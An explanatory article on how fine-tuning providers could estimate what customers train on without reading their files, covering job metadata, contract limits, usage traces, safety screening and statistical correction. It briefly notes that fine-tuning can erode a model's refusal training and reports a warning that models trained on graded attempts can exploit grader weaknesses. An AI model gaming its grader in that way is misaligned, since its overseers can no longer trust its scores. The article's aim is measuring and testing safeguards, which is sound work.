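# Inferring what customers fine-tune on without reading their private data

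## What a fine-tuning provider holds, and what it wants to know

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a customer's own examples, so that it behaves as those examples show. Language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several companies, or providers, sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads the examples in a training file, and the provider trains a version of its model on that file. Each training run is called a job. Afterwards, only the customer can send requests to the tuned model.

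Training files often contain material a business would not show to outsiders, such as support mail, contracts and medical notes, so providers promise not to browse them. But a provider that holds thousands of these files has good reasons to want to know roughly what they contain as a whole. Companies and researchers have developed several ways to estimate this, all of them partial.

### A training file in three lines

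Suppose an online furniture shop wants a model that sends each incoming message to the right department. Its training file might begin like this:

```
{"message": "The lamp arrived with a cracked base.", "answer": "damage"}
{"message": "Wo bleibt meine Bestellung?", "answer": "delivery"}
{"message": "Please cancel the chair I ordered on Tuesday.", "answer": "cancellation"}
```

Each line pairs an input with the answer the shop wants. During training, software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the wanted answer becomes more likely after that input. With enough lines, the model also labels messages that were never in the file. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, requires at least ten lines. Its guide *Supervised fine-tuning* reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. The answers can come from a model instead of people,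 and the guide explains how to collect a large model's answers and train a smaller model on them.

Training on example answers is the default method, but a service may offer two others. One uses preference pairs, where each line of the data holds a prompt and two answers, with the better one marked. This suits matters of taste, where no single answer is correct, and OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* recommends it for summaries and for the tone of chat messages. OpenAI also advises customers to train on the preferred answers first, then run the preference job on the resulting model. A customer who follows this advice runs two jobs for one product, so a count of jobs would include that product twice.

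The remaining method uses graded attempts. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is software or another model that scores answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes how the service draws several answers from the model for each prompt, grades each one, and shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In OpenAI's worked example, the model fills in security questionnaires for an invented company. Half of the score depends on whether the model gives the right verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and half on another model's rating of the explanation. The company's entire security policy is in the grader's instructions, not in the training file, so someone who read the whole file would still miss much of what shaped the model's training.

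### What the estimate is for

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests and to behave safely in other ways. Fine-tuning changes the same weights, so it can undo some of that training, even if the customer doesn't intend it. Some providers test each tuned model and block it if it fails. Because these tests happen after fine-tuning, they are less help to a safety team that wants to know, before a new base model goes on sale, how well its safeguards will survive customers' fine-tuning.

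That team has to run an experiment in which it fine-tunes the new model on each of several test datasets and compares the model's answers to harmful requests before and after. The result holds for those datasets, but it may not hold for customers' models if, for example, the team tests on English chat logs while most customers train on Portuguese invoices. Testing on the customers' own files would solve this, but the provider has promised not to do that. So the team wants stand-ins that resemble the real files. To choose them, it needs to know the mix, meaning the shares of all customer fine-tuning that fall into each task, language, format and size class.

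These are easy to write down for the furniture shop's three lines. The task is classification, the language is two parts English to one part German, the format is a short message followed by a one-word label, and the size is three examples. Real files are harder to describe, especially by task. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) lists classification, question answering, summarization, code, structured output, specialist language and the calling of software tools among the best uses of example answers. A file that trains a model to summarize medical papers in a fixed layout fits at least three of those categories. Any figure for "summarization" therefore depends on the list of tasks and on whether a file can count under more than one.

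Format covers the training method, whether an example is a single question or a long conversation, and whether the answers are prose or structured data. Size can mean the number of examples or the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). A job with example answers can use as few as ten lines, while OpenAI allows up to 50,000 examples in a file for graded attempts.

A safety team also needs to know how often properties occur together in the same file. If it learns that 30% of files are classification and 20% are in German, the share that is German classification could still be anything from zero to 20%. Four separate lists of shares are useful, but the team cannot decide from them alone which test files to build.

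### A share of what?

A task's share of fine-tuning depends on the unit counted, and changing the unit can change which task is most common. For example, a provider might have ten customers. One runs 90 translation jobs, perhaps one for each language pair or each setting it wants to try, and the other nine run one classification job each. Translation then accounts for 91% of jobs (90 of 99) but only 10% of customers.

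It helps to write the calculation in a general form. Give each job a weight. The share of a task is the total weight of the jobs with that task, divided by the total weight of all jobs:

share of a task = (sum of weights of its jobs) ÷ (sum of weights of all jobs)

If every job has a weight of 1, the weights add up to the number of jobs. They add up to the number of customers if each job's weight is 1 divided by the number of jobs its customer ran, so the 90 translation jobs, at 1/90 each, count as one customer. The weight can also be the number of tokens in the job's training run, or the number of requests the tuned model later handles.

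Some invented details show how far these can diverge. Each translation job trains on 100,000 tokens and each classification job on 2 million, so translation accounts for 9 million of the 27 million tokens. The translation customer keeps only the best of its 90 models, which handles 6 million requests a month. The nine classifiers together handle 4 million.

| Counting unit | Translation's share | Question it suits |
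|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10% | What does a typical customer train for? |
| Jobs | 91% | What passes through the provider's checks on tuned models? |
| Training tokens | 33% | Where does the computing time go? |
| Later use of the tuned model | 60% | What do the people at the other end meet? |

The choice of unit also changes the safety result. Suppose the team finds that safeguards fail in 1% of models tuned for translation and in 10% of models tuned for classification (again, invented figures). The failure rate is then 1.8% when averaged over jobs but 9.1% when averaged over customers, about five times as high, even though the tests and models are the same.

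Customers are probably the best unit to start from when choosing test datasets, because ninety near-identical jobs from one customer add little variety, and most of the resulting models may never be used. Later use is a better guide to how much harm a failure could do, though the provider only learns about it once the tuned models have been running for a while. Jobs are the easiest to count, so they are the most likely to appear in charts.

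Under its standard contract, OpenAI lets a company's affiliates share one account and one organization number, or buy separately under their own, so a corporate group can appear as one customer or as several.

### What "not reading" can mean

A provider that says it does not read its customers' files could be making quite different promises.

The promise could mean that no employee reads the files, though software still may. A language model could go through every file and note "translation, German to English, 400 lines" without breaking the promise. In practice, even this promise tends to have exceptions. According to the summary in *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, a narrow set of authorized OpenAI employees can access customers' data for specific permitted reasons.

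Not reading customers' data could mean that no program reads a training file except to run the customer's own job, since training itself requires a program to read the file. OpenAI does not follow this rule, because for training on graded attempts it puts every training file through an automated safety screening before training begins. A provider that did follow it would have to estimate the mix from the job record alone, which is what the service stores about a job apart from the examples, such as its method and date.

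It could also mean that nobody can learn anything about a single customer from what the provider publishes. This promise concerns only the output, so it can hold or fail regardless of who or what read the files. Employees could read everything and publish only that about a third of customers train classifiers, which wouldn't identify anyone. But even if no human saw the files, the provider could publish that one customer in Iceland is training a model on asylum rulings, and anyone in that line of work in Reykjavík could guess who it was.

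These promises call for different machinery, and a system can be excellent at one of them and offer nothing on another.

### What the contracts allow

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of AI models, including OpenAI's, through its development platform, Foundry. For the models it sells directly there, Microsoft promises that a customer's training data is not available to other customers or to OpenAI. Nobody may use that data to train a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) without the customer's permission, and Microsoft does not use customer data to improve its own or anyone else's products without explicit permission. When Microsoft tests a tuned model for safety, the service logs only whether the model is deployable. Authorized employees can look at prompts and outputs that the abuse-monitoring system has flagged, but that rule concerns traffic to running models rather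 than uploaded training files. For other models in the catalogue of its older portal, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* similarly promises that uploaded training data is not used to train or improve any model, except as the customer directs.

In the May 2025 version of its contract, OpenAI agrees to use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It will not use that content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Customer content also counts as confidential information, which OpenAI may share with employees and contractors who need to know it. ConductAtlas (2026) records the same usage clause, word for word, in the agreement in force in 2026, which it dates to 1 December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026.

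OpenAI's contract does not make clear whether it may tally its customers' tasks. Its data guide separates customer content from "system data", which includes analytics and usage statistics that contain no customer content, and a table of task shares would seem to count as system data. But a program has to process the content to produce that table, and the contract allows this only for certain purposes. Checking whether safeguards survive fine-tuning could plausibly count as preventing abuse, but using the same table to decide which features to build next is hard to describe as anything but improving the service. Microsoft's terms are more restrictive. Microsoft says it stores and processes data to provide the service and to monitor for uses that break its terms, and research on the safeguards of a future model is not obviously either of those.

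A provider can avoid this doubt by asking customers to share their data. OpenAI lets customers share their fine-tuning data, and its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* lists identifying usage patterns among the uses of that data. But sharing is off by default, and customers with OpenAI's strictest data-retention setting cannot switch it on. Those who do share must leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. OpenAI also offers customers who share data from graded-attempt jobs a discount on running the resulting model. The shared data will therefore over-represent those jobs and under-represent private material, so the files that most need a stand-in are the least likely to be included.

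A fine-tuning provider holds its customers' training data in readable form. OpenAI, for example, keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. The limits apply to how the provider may use this data.

### Who still takes customers' files

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out a three-step wind-down of its self-serve fine-tuning platform. From 7 May 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one. From 2 July 2026, organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could not start new jobs either. From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers can no longer create new jobs. Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

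That last provision has limited value because OpenAI says it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes either model on the last permitted day will be able to use it for about a week. The graded-attempts method has in effect ended already, because OpenAI offered it only on a model called o4-mini, which it scheduled for shutdown, along with its tuned versions, on 23 October 2026.

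Other large services still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft's Foundry supports all three methods, on OpenAI's models and on open ones (models whose weights anyone can download). AWS's *DPO* documents training on customers' preference pairs, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers the same for Amazon's own Nova models. Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning* explains that the company, a smaller one that hosts open models, takes both example answers and preference pairs.

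Fireworks AI, a similar company, lets customers keep the training file on their own machines, convert the text to tokens there and send the tokens in batches as training proceeds. Tokens are easy to convert back into text, so this hides little from a determined provider. But the provider may not have a complete file to use in a later tally.

None of these companies appears to have published a breakdown of its customers' training files by task, whether measured in customers, jobs or any other unit. They do publish advice on what fine-tuning is good for. Microsoft lists seven best uses for fine-tuning on example answers, but doesn't say what share of fine-tuning each accounts for.

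## What a job record reveals: OpenAI's fine-tuning service

A provider has to store some facts about every job to schedule and bill it, and it can count those facts without opening the training file. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lists what the service returns for each job: the base model, the training method and its settings, the number of tokens trained, the start and finish times, the outcome, and IDs for the customer organization and the training file. The list omits the file's size, but the provider can get it from the system that stores the file.

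An epoch is one full pass through the training file, and the batch size is the number of examples the software processes before it updates the weights.

| Field | Task | Language | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | Chat or plain text | – |
| Method | Weak hint | – | Example answers, preference pairs or graded attempts | – |
| Epochs, batch size | – | – | – | Needed to turn tokens or steps into examples |
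| Trained tokens | – | Hint at the script, if combined with file size | – | Amount of text |
| File size | – | Hint at the script, if combined with tokens | – | Rough amount of text |
| Name suffix, metadata pairs | Whatever the customer wrote | Whatever the customer wrote | Whatever the customer wrote | Whatever the customer wrote |
| Grader | Often a full description | Language of the instructions | Often the layout of the answers | – |
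| Status, errors | – | – | Whether the file was malformed | – |

Format is the easiest of the four quantities to infer. OpenAI requires one file layout for chat models, another for older text-completion models and a third for preference pairs. The base model and the method together therefore show which layout the customer used. They don't show whether an example is a single question or a long conversation, or whether the answers are prose or structured data.

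The IDs help a provider decide what to count. It can use the organization's ID to count customers instead of jobs. If ten jobs share a training file ID and differ only in their number of epochs or their seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a training run), the customer was probably trying out settings. When a customer runs a preference job on a model it has already tuned, the second job's base-model field should hold the first model's name, so the provider can count the two jobs as one product.

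A job's status can be validating, queued, running, succeeded, failed or cancelled. For a failed job, the record gives an error code, a message and the parameter at fault, which is usually the training file or the validation file (a second set of examples that the service uses to measure progress). A provider could use these errors to find out how often customers upload malformed files, but status is more useful for filtering out jobs that failed before training, because they produced no model whose safeguards could be tested.

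### From tokens to examples

OpenAI defines trained tokens as the billable tokens that a job processed. For a job with example answers, that is roughly the number of tokens in the file times the number of epochs. A record might show 1,200,000 trained tokens and 3 epochs:

1,200,000 ÷ 3 = 400,000 tokens per pass

The file could then hold 2,000 examples of 200 tokens each, or 50 examples of 8,000 tokens each. The first might be customer messages with short replies, and the second might be contracts with summaries. A safety team would build very different test files to imitate them.

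OpenAI can find out whether a training file has 50 examples or 2,000 by counting its lines, without anyone reading it. The files use a format called JSONL, which puts each example on its own line. The service validates each file before training starts, and the program that does this can also count the lines and store the total.

If the provider didn't save a line count, it can estimate one from the length of the training run. Each training step uses one batch, so the number of examples is about the number of steps times the batch size, divided by the number of epochs. A run of 1,500 steps over 3 epochs with a batch size of 4 gives 2,000 examples. The progress messages that OpenAI documents for graded-attempts jobs include the total number of steps.

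Even with a line count, the average length can mislead. *LobRA* (2025), a paper about training models for several customers at once, plots the lengths of examples in three fine-tuning datasets. Most are relatively short, and the distribution is skewed. A file with 2,000 lines and 400,000 tokens averages 200 tokens per line, but it could have 1,900 lines of 100 tokens and 100 lines of 2,100. To detect this skew, the validation program would have to store a count for each band of lengths instead of a single total.

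The conversion works less well for the other methods. A preference example includes two answers, so the same number of tokens means fewer examples. With graded attempts, much of the text is written by the model and isn't in the customer's file. In a sample progress message from OpenAI, a single step involved 1.67 million reasoning tokens, the working a model writes out before it answers. Dividing this by the average per attempt, also given in the message, gives 501 attempts.

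### Guessing the script from the file size

A file's size and token count together give a hint about its language, or at least its script. Most software stores text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter and three for most Chinese characters. An English token covers about four characters, or four bytes. If a Russian token also covered four letters, it would take up eight bytes. A 400,000-token file would then be about 1.6 million bytes in English and 3.2 million in Russian.

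Escape codes can easily spoil this inference. A JSONL file may represent a single letter as a six-byte code, made up of a backslash, the letter u and four more characters. The service converts the codes back into letters before training, so they make the file larger without changing the number of tokens. The Russian file would grow from 3.2 million bytes to 9.6 million. Some common programming tools write escape codes by default, so a customer can use them without noticing. Different languages can also produce the same ratio of bytes to tokens. Escaped Chinese at one character per token comes to six bytes per token, as does unescaped Russian at three letters per token.

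Punctuation and field names distort the ratio too, especially in files with short examples. In the first line of the furniture shop's file, 29 of the 72 characters are formatting, such as braces, quotation marks and field names. Even without this distortion, the ratio does little to distinguish English from Dutch, since both use the Latin alphabet.

A provider could avoid most of these problems by having the validation program decode the text and count the letters in each writing system. The program would examine the text more closely than a line counter does, but it would still store only a few numbers.

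### Where metadata stops being neutral

OpenAI's reference page *Fine Tuning* separates the fields that the customer sets from those that the service computes. The computed fields, such as trained tokens and status, are fairly harmless in bulk. Some customer-set fields are harmless too, because they are numbers or menu choices, but others are free text.

A customer can add a suffix of up to 64 characters, which appears in the tuned model's name. It can also attach up to 16 metadata pairs, each with a key of up to 64 characters and a value of up to 512. The metadata can therefore hold 9,216 characters, or about 1,500 English words. If the customer connects the job to Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments, the record also includes the project name and any tags the customer chose.

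To take three invented examples, the suffix "returns-classifier-de" would reveal the task and probably the language, "project-falcon-layoffs" might reveal something the customer hasn't told its staff, and "test-3" would reveal nothing useful. A provider that tallied suffixes would be reading private text, and it would learn mostly about the customers who choose descriptive names.

The problem is worse with graded attempts, because the job record includes the grader. Here, too, a provider could look only at the menu choices. For graders that compare two texts, OpenAI offers several similarity scores, including BLEU, designed for translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries. A grader that checks whether two strings are equal suggests short, fixed answers. These are only hints, since customers can use any of these graders for other purposes.

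The rest of the grader may describe the task outright. One type of grader lists the labels that the grading model can assign. Another includes source code that the customer wrote. In OpenAI's security-questionnaire example, the grader's instructions contain scoring rules, sample answers with their marks, and the company's security policy. The job request also defines a layout for the answers, named "security_assistant", with two fields, "compliant" and "explanation". A reader could probably guess the task from those three names alone.

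A promise not to read training files protects customers much less if employees can browse the job records. A provider that takes the promise seriously would treat the computed fields and menu choices as ordinary statistics, but protect graders, suffixes and metadata pairs as strictly as the training examples.

### What researchers get from logs of model use

No provider appears to have released its fine-tuning job records. The nearest public equivalents are traces, which are logs of customers' requests to running models. Companies share them mainly to help researchers find ways to run data centres more efficiently.

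In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) released a trace of 1.48 billion requests to 57 models, collected over four months from a commercial model marketplace. Each entry includes the time, the model, and the number of tokens in the request and in the answer. These fields were enough to describe how demand rises and falls for different kinds of model, but software had to read the prompts to determine what share of requests went to each task.

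They first took 20,000 requests that the company had already approved for research and sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each to a Google service that sorts text by topic. They discarded topics with a confidence below 0.5 and mapped the rest onto ten categories of their own. They then trained a small language model, BERT, on these labelled requests to assign the same categories. They ran it on the company's servers over a random sample of 100,000 requests, allowed up to two categories per request, and stored the results without links to individual users.

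Science (including mathematics and engineering) accounted for nearly half of the requests. Writing, role-play and entertainment had substantial shares, while programming, law and commerce were less common. The science figure is surprising because the marketplace's catalogue includes several models whose names suggest they were made for role-play. The figure may be right, but the account of the method gives no accuracy for either classifier. BERT was trained to reproduce Google's labels, so it would have reproduced Google's mistakes too. Long prompts could also be misclassified, because they may open with standing instructions that have little to do with the question at the end. A hand-checked sample would have allowed a correction for these errors. Because the shares count requests, a few heavy users could account for much of any category.

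Zhang and colleagues also test how much token counts alone can reveal by comparing request lengths across the ten categories. In law, science, finance, health and social conversation, many requests have one of a few exact lengths, perhaps because an application repeatedly sends the same template. Writing, entertainment and role-play requests vary widely, with no typical length. Answer lengths also separate some tasks. The median answer length peaks at about 950 tokens for programming and about 860 for science, but stays near 140 for social conversation and 155 for writing, however long the request is.

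Lengths can therefore help separate technical work from chat, but not programming from science, or writing from social conversation. The same probably applies to training files. If nearly all the lines in a file are the same length, the customer probably generated them from a template, but the template could be about anything.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and Standhartinger, 2026) provides a longer trace, covering a full year of requests to one company's models, including rarely used ones, and analyzes the requests by user as well as by model. But a log of general model use is weak evidence about fine-tuning. Customers tune a model when the ordinary one doesn't do what they want or costs too much, so the most common tasks in ordinary use may be the ones that need no tuning.

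*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines tuned models in use, based on a week of traffic in October 2025 at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in production. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that many fine-tuning jobs produce instead of a whole new model. For one base model in one region, the five busiest adapters received more than 70% of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1%.

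If customers of a fine-tuning service behave like this company, most of the jobs in a tally would be for models that hardly anyone uses, and a tally weighted by later use would mostly reflect a handful of models. That is a big assumption, because this company runs adapters for hundreds of its own products. Jaiswal and colleagues don't report what any of the adapters were for.

### What research on fine-tuning services uses instead

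Engineers who design fine-tuning services need realistic jobs to test their designs on. They usually take the timing of the jobs from a real computer cluster and make up the rest, so their papers usually don't show the real mix of jobs.

In *tLoRA*, Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested a way of training many adapters together. They used a trace from a real cluster that recorded when jobs arrived, how many processors they received and how long they ran, but had no details specific to adapters. For each job, they randomly chose a batch size of 1, 2, 4 or 8, an adapter size from a similar list, and one of two base models. By default, every job trained on GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, so the simulated jobs had realistic arrival times but no variety in training data.

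In *PromptTuner*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a more varied set of tasks. Their system improves the instructions placed before a request without changing the model's weights, so it is related to fine-tuning but is not an example of it. They examined a two-hour trace from an unnamed institute and ran their main tests on three 20-minute traces from a data centre, the busiest of which had 260 jobs. The traces recorded only when each job started, how many processors it used and how long it took. Gao and colleagues therefore split 12 public datasets into 120 tasks, covering dialogue, summaries, question answering and story writing, and gave each job a randomly chosen task that matched its computing time.

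*Loquetier* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) used two public datasets, GSM8K and the general-instruction collection Alpaca, for the fine-tuning half of its tests. Its "real-world" workload came from a trace of requests to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, so it reflects how models are used but gives no evidence of what customers train them on.

The papers don't need to know what customers' jobs contain, because a scheduler works the same whether a job is about invoices or algebra, provided that the lengths and running times are plausible. But this leaves the public knowing something about when tuning jobs arrive and how long they run, in a few clusters over short periods, and almost nothing about what is in them. GSM8K appears often because it is free and familiar to researchers, so its frequency is not evidence that customers tune models to do school mathematics.

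A provider is in a much better position because it could use its own records to produce a complete breakdown of every customer's jobs by method, number of examples and example length, without anyone reading a training file.

### What the numbers leave out

Even a complete breakdown of that kind would not show what the training data is about. Two jobs can use the same base model and method, and each train on 2,000 examples of 200 tokens, when one file contains refund requests and the other medical notes. For a team choosing test data, that difference may matter more than anything in the record.

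A customer's intent is even harder to infer. A file of insulting messages could train a filter to catch insults or a chatbot to produce them. The answers in the file would usually show which purpose the customer had, but the job record would look the same in both cases.

The record points to a results file with measurements from the training run, which provide some evidence of quality. They show how closely the model came to match the customer's answers, but not whether those answers were good. A model could easily learn to match a file with the same wrong answer on every line. OpenAI also warns that a model trained on graded attempts can earn high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the grader.

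Metadata is most informative about whether a job was a trial. Cancelled runs, ten-line files, repeated runs on the same file and a tuned model that never receives a request all suggest one, but each sign can be wrong. A model with no requests may be intended for tax season, and a customer who ran the same file five times may have put the fifth model into production. A provider could exclude every job whose model had no traffic within, say, three months, but that would remove some real products along with the experiments.

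## Automated checks on training files at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI already run software that reads customers' training files to find harmful material. Similar software with different instructions could count the ordinary tasks that a job record doesn't show.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a 2025 page, describes the procedure for GPT-4-generation models. Before training starts, the service scores the customer's data for four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails. The customer gets a message naming the kinds of harm and pays nothing.

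If the file passes, the service trains the model, simulates a conversation with it, and checks its answers for the same four kinds of harm. A model that produces harmful answers too often cannot be deployed. Customers cannot change the thresholds for this test, and looser content filters they have set up elsewhere don't affect it.

The tests run in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's other data. Microsoft stores no training data as part of the tests, and its current terms confirm that it keeps only the verdict. According to Microsoft's current guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, when a customer pauses a job, the partly trained model becomes available only after these safety evaluations finish.

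The software computes more information about a training file than it stores. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) quoted an error message that included "violence (70)" and a heading for the line numbers of harmful examples. The check therefore seems to score individual lines and count the harmful ones. Ayala's organization needed those lines to train a classifier.

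### OpenAI's file screening and 13 categories

OpenAI also checks both the file and the tuned model. Its guide to training on example answers describes only the model test, so the main evidence about the file screening is the error message customers post when a file fails. According to the message, the file has "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or attempts to create model outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests a threshold, but the message doesn't give one.

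After training, OpenAI tests the model's behavior in 13 categories. Eight cover harassment, hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, including separate categories for threats and for content about minors. The other five are illicit instructions, propaganda, sensitive data, highly sensitive data, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed.

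According to a developer's log from February 2026, in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, the service validated the files in seven seconds, trained for about 47 minutes, created the model and only then began to evaluate it against the usage policies. One test was named "refusals_v3", so it presumably checks whether the model still declines harmful requests. An internal error stopped that test three times, and the job failed even though training had succeeded.

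Customers can see the category results in the job. OpenAI's guide also tells them to look for events of the type "moderation_checks", although OpenAI's reference page for those events lists only the types "message" and "metrics".

### Why a filter's results don't describe ordinary tasks

A file of German invoices and a file of English product descriptions should both pass every check, so the verdict wouldn't distinguish them. OpenAI's category results could show how often tuned models fail in a category such as self-harm, but not whether the models were tuned for translation or summarization.

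Blocking files also skews a tally of finished jobs. Customers who train filters for abusive messages need abusive messages in their data, so their files are more likely to fail the checks, and the tally would undercount that kind of work. This is a serious problem for anyone estimating what customers are trying to build, but a minor one for a team that only wants to imitate the models customers end up with.

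### Turning the filter into a census

A provider could take a census of fine-tuning tasks by adding a step that labels every file. A program inside the service would draw perhaps 20 random lines from each file, and a language model would assign each line a task, a language and a format from a fixed list. The program would then discard the text, keep the labels, and add them up across customers.

The list could start with the uses Microsoft recommends for tuned models: classification, summarization, formatting, turning plain language into code, and setting a style or tone. Microsoft also recommends fine-tuning to cut costs, but that reason for training can't be seen in the text. The list would also need "other" and "unclear", and a large "other" share would be a sign that the list was poor.

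A fixed list of task labels protects privacy because a label such as "classification" can't include a customer's name or a phrase from a contract. Open-ended clustering can find tasks that aren't on the list, but the census can't.

The program should store the three labels together, so that it can count German classification files directly. But some combinations will belong to only one or two customers, so the provider would have to withhold small groups or add noise to the counts.

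Keeping only the label is also harder than it sounds. To count customers instead of jobs, the program has to track which labels belong to the same customer, and it can't calculate each job's weight until the counting period ends. Until then, it needs a table that links customers to tasks. That table reveals much less than the files do, but it would still interest a competitor.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has run a similar system every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. The system draws a random sample that favors widely seen and risky-looking posts, a language model labels each one against a written policy, and the final calculation corrects for the sampling bias. Pinterest's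 enforcement models influence which posts enter the sample, but their scores never serve as labels, so a change in what Pinterest blocks doesn't change the standard for measuring violations. A fine-tuning provider would likewise need to keep its filter's scores out of the labels it uses to estimate what customers train on.

### Files that mix tasks

Suppose one customer's file has 100 lines of classification, and another's has 60 lines of classification and 40 of summarization. If each file is labeled with its most common task, classification accounts for 100% of files and summarization for 0%. If a file counts under every task it contains, classification appears in 100% of files and summarization in 50%. If files have equal weight and each file's weight is split in proportion to its lines, classification gets 80% and summarization 20%.

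Splitting the vote is the best default because a random sample of lines matches a file's proportions on average, even if the program reads only a few lines from each file. Counting every task present is much less reliable because the result depends on how many lines the program reads. If a tenth of a long file is translation, a sample of 20 lines misses it about 12% of the time, and a sample of five misses it 59% of the time.

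Labelling errors make this worse. If the model wrongly marks 5% of ordinary lines as medical, and these errors are independent, a 20-line sample from a file with no medical content has a 64% chance of including at least one line marked as medical.

With split votes, two files that are each half classification and half summarization give the same totals as one classification file and one summarization file. A safety team would build different test files to imitate each pair, so the census should also record how many files are mixed.

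### Correcting the count

Suppose the census covers 5,000 files and the classifier flags 8% of them, or 400, as medical. The true share could be much lower, depending on the classifier's sensitivity (the share of medical files it flags) and its specificity (the share of other files it doesn't flag).

The flagged files are a mixture of medical files that the classifier caught and other files that it flagged by mistake:

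observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains its derivation and limits. The formula is also called "adjusted count" in machine learning, and *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it.

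With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the calculation is:

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85 = 3.5%

The classifier flags 159 of the roughly 176 medical files, but it also flags 241 files that aren't medical, so most of the 400 flagged files are false positives.

The answer depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected share | Medical files |
|---|---|---|
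| 0.97 | 5.7% | 287 |
| 0.95 | 3.5% | 176 |
| 0.93 | 1.2% | 60 |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.91 | −1.2% | Impossible |

Lowering the assumed specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 cuts the estimated share of medical files by about two thirds. Lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 has a much smaller effect, raising the estimate only from 3.5% to 4.0%. A negative estimate means that the assumed error rates can't be right for these files, as Edwards and colleagues explain.

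### Why rare categories suffer most

When a category is rare, nearly all files fall outside it, so there are far more chances for a false alarm than for a miss. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of views go to forbidden posts and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of what it flags is then a mistake, even though its specificity is 99.9%.

Classifier errors distort estimates less for common categories than for rare ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimated the share of add-on packages for AI agents that have security vulnerabilities. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. Correcting for these error rates only raised the estimate from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

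Small numbers of customers add to the difficulty. Microsoft wrote in February 2026 that "hundreds of customers" had used tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If there were 400 customers and 12 of them (3%) worked on medical text, a classifier with a specificity of 0.95 would wrongly flag about 19 of the other 388.

The error rates are estimates too. Edwards and colleagues give the example of an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the corrected figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The standard error is large mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

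In the medical example, the same formula would give a 95% interval of about 1% to 6% around the 3.5% estimate, even if reviewers measured the classifier's error rates on 100 medical files and 500 others.

The hardest part of the design is getting correct labels for those 600 files. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring error rates on items drawn from the same sample as the estimate. Pinterest can show its posts to reviewers, but a fine-tuning provider has promised not to show customers' files to anyone. The provider could measure error rates on public datasets or on files that customers have agreed to share, but a classifier that does well on those may do worse on confidential contracts.

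Other researchers have faced this problem with less at stake. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's error rates on comparisons involving AI-written reviews of scientific papers, then applied them to comparisons between human reviews. It describes the assumption that these rates carry over as plausible but untested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also notes that reusing measured error rates across the models under evaluation assumes that the judge's errors stay the same. It warns that the correction for these errors becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1.

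One way to check the labels is to show each customer theirs and ask whether it is right. The customer already knows what is in the file, so nobody else has to read it. Customers who answer may not be typical, but their answers would at least concern real private files.

### Rejected files that passed the public tool

OpenAI offers developers a public moderation tool that checks text for harmful content. Several developers have reported that their files passed this tool but failed the screening for fine-tuning. The reports come from individuals with a grievance, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect most of the files.

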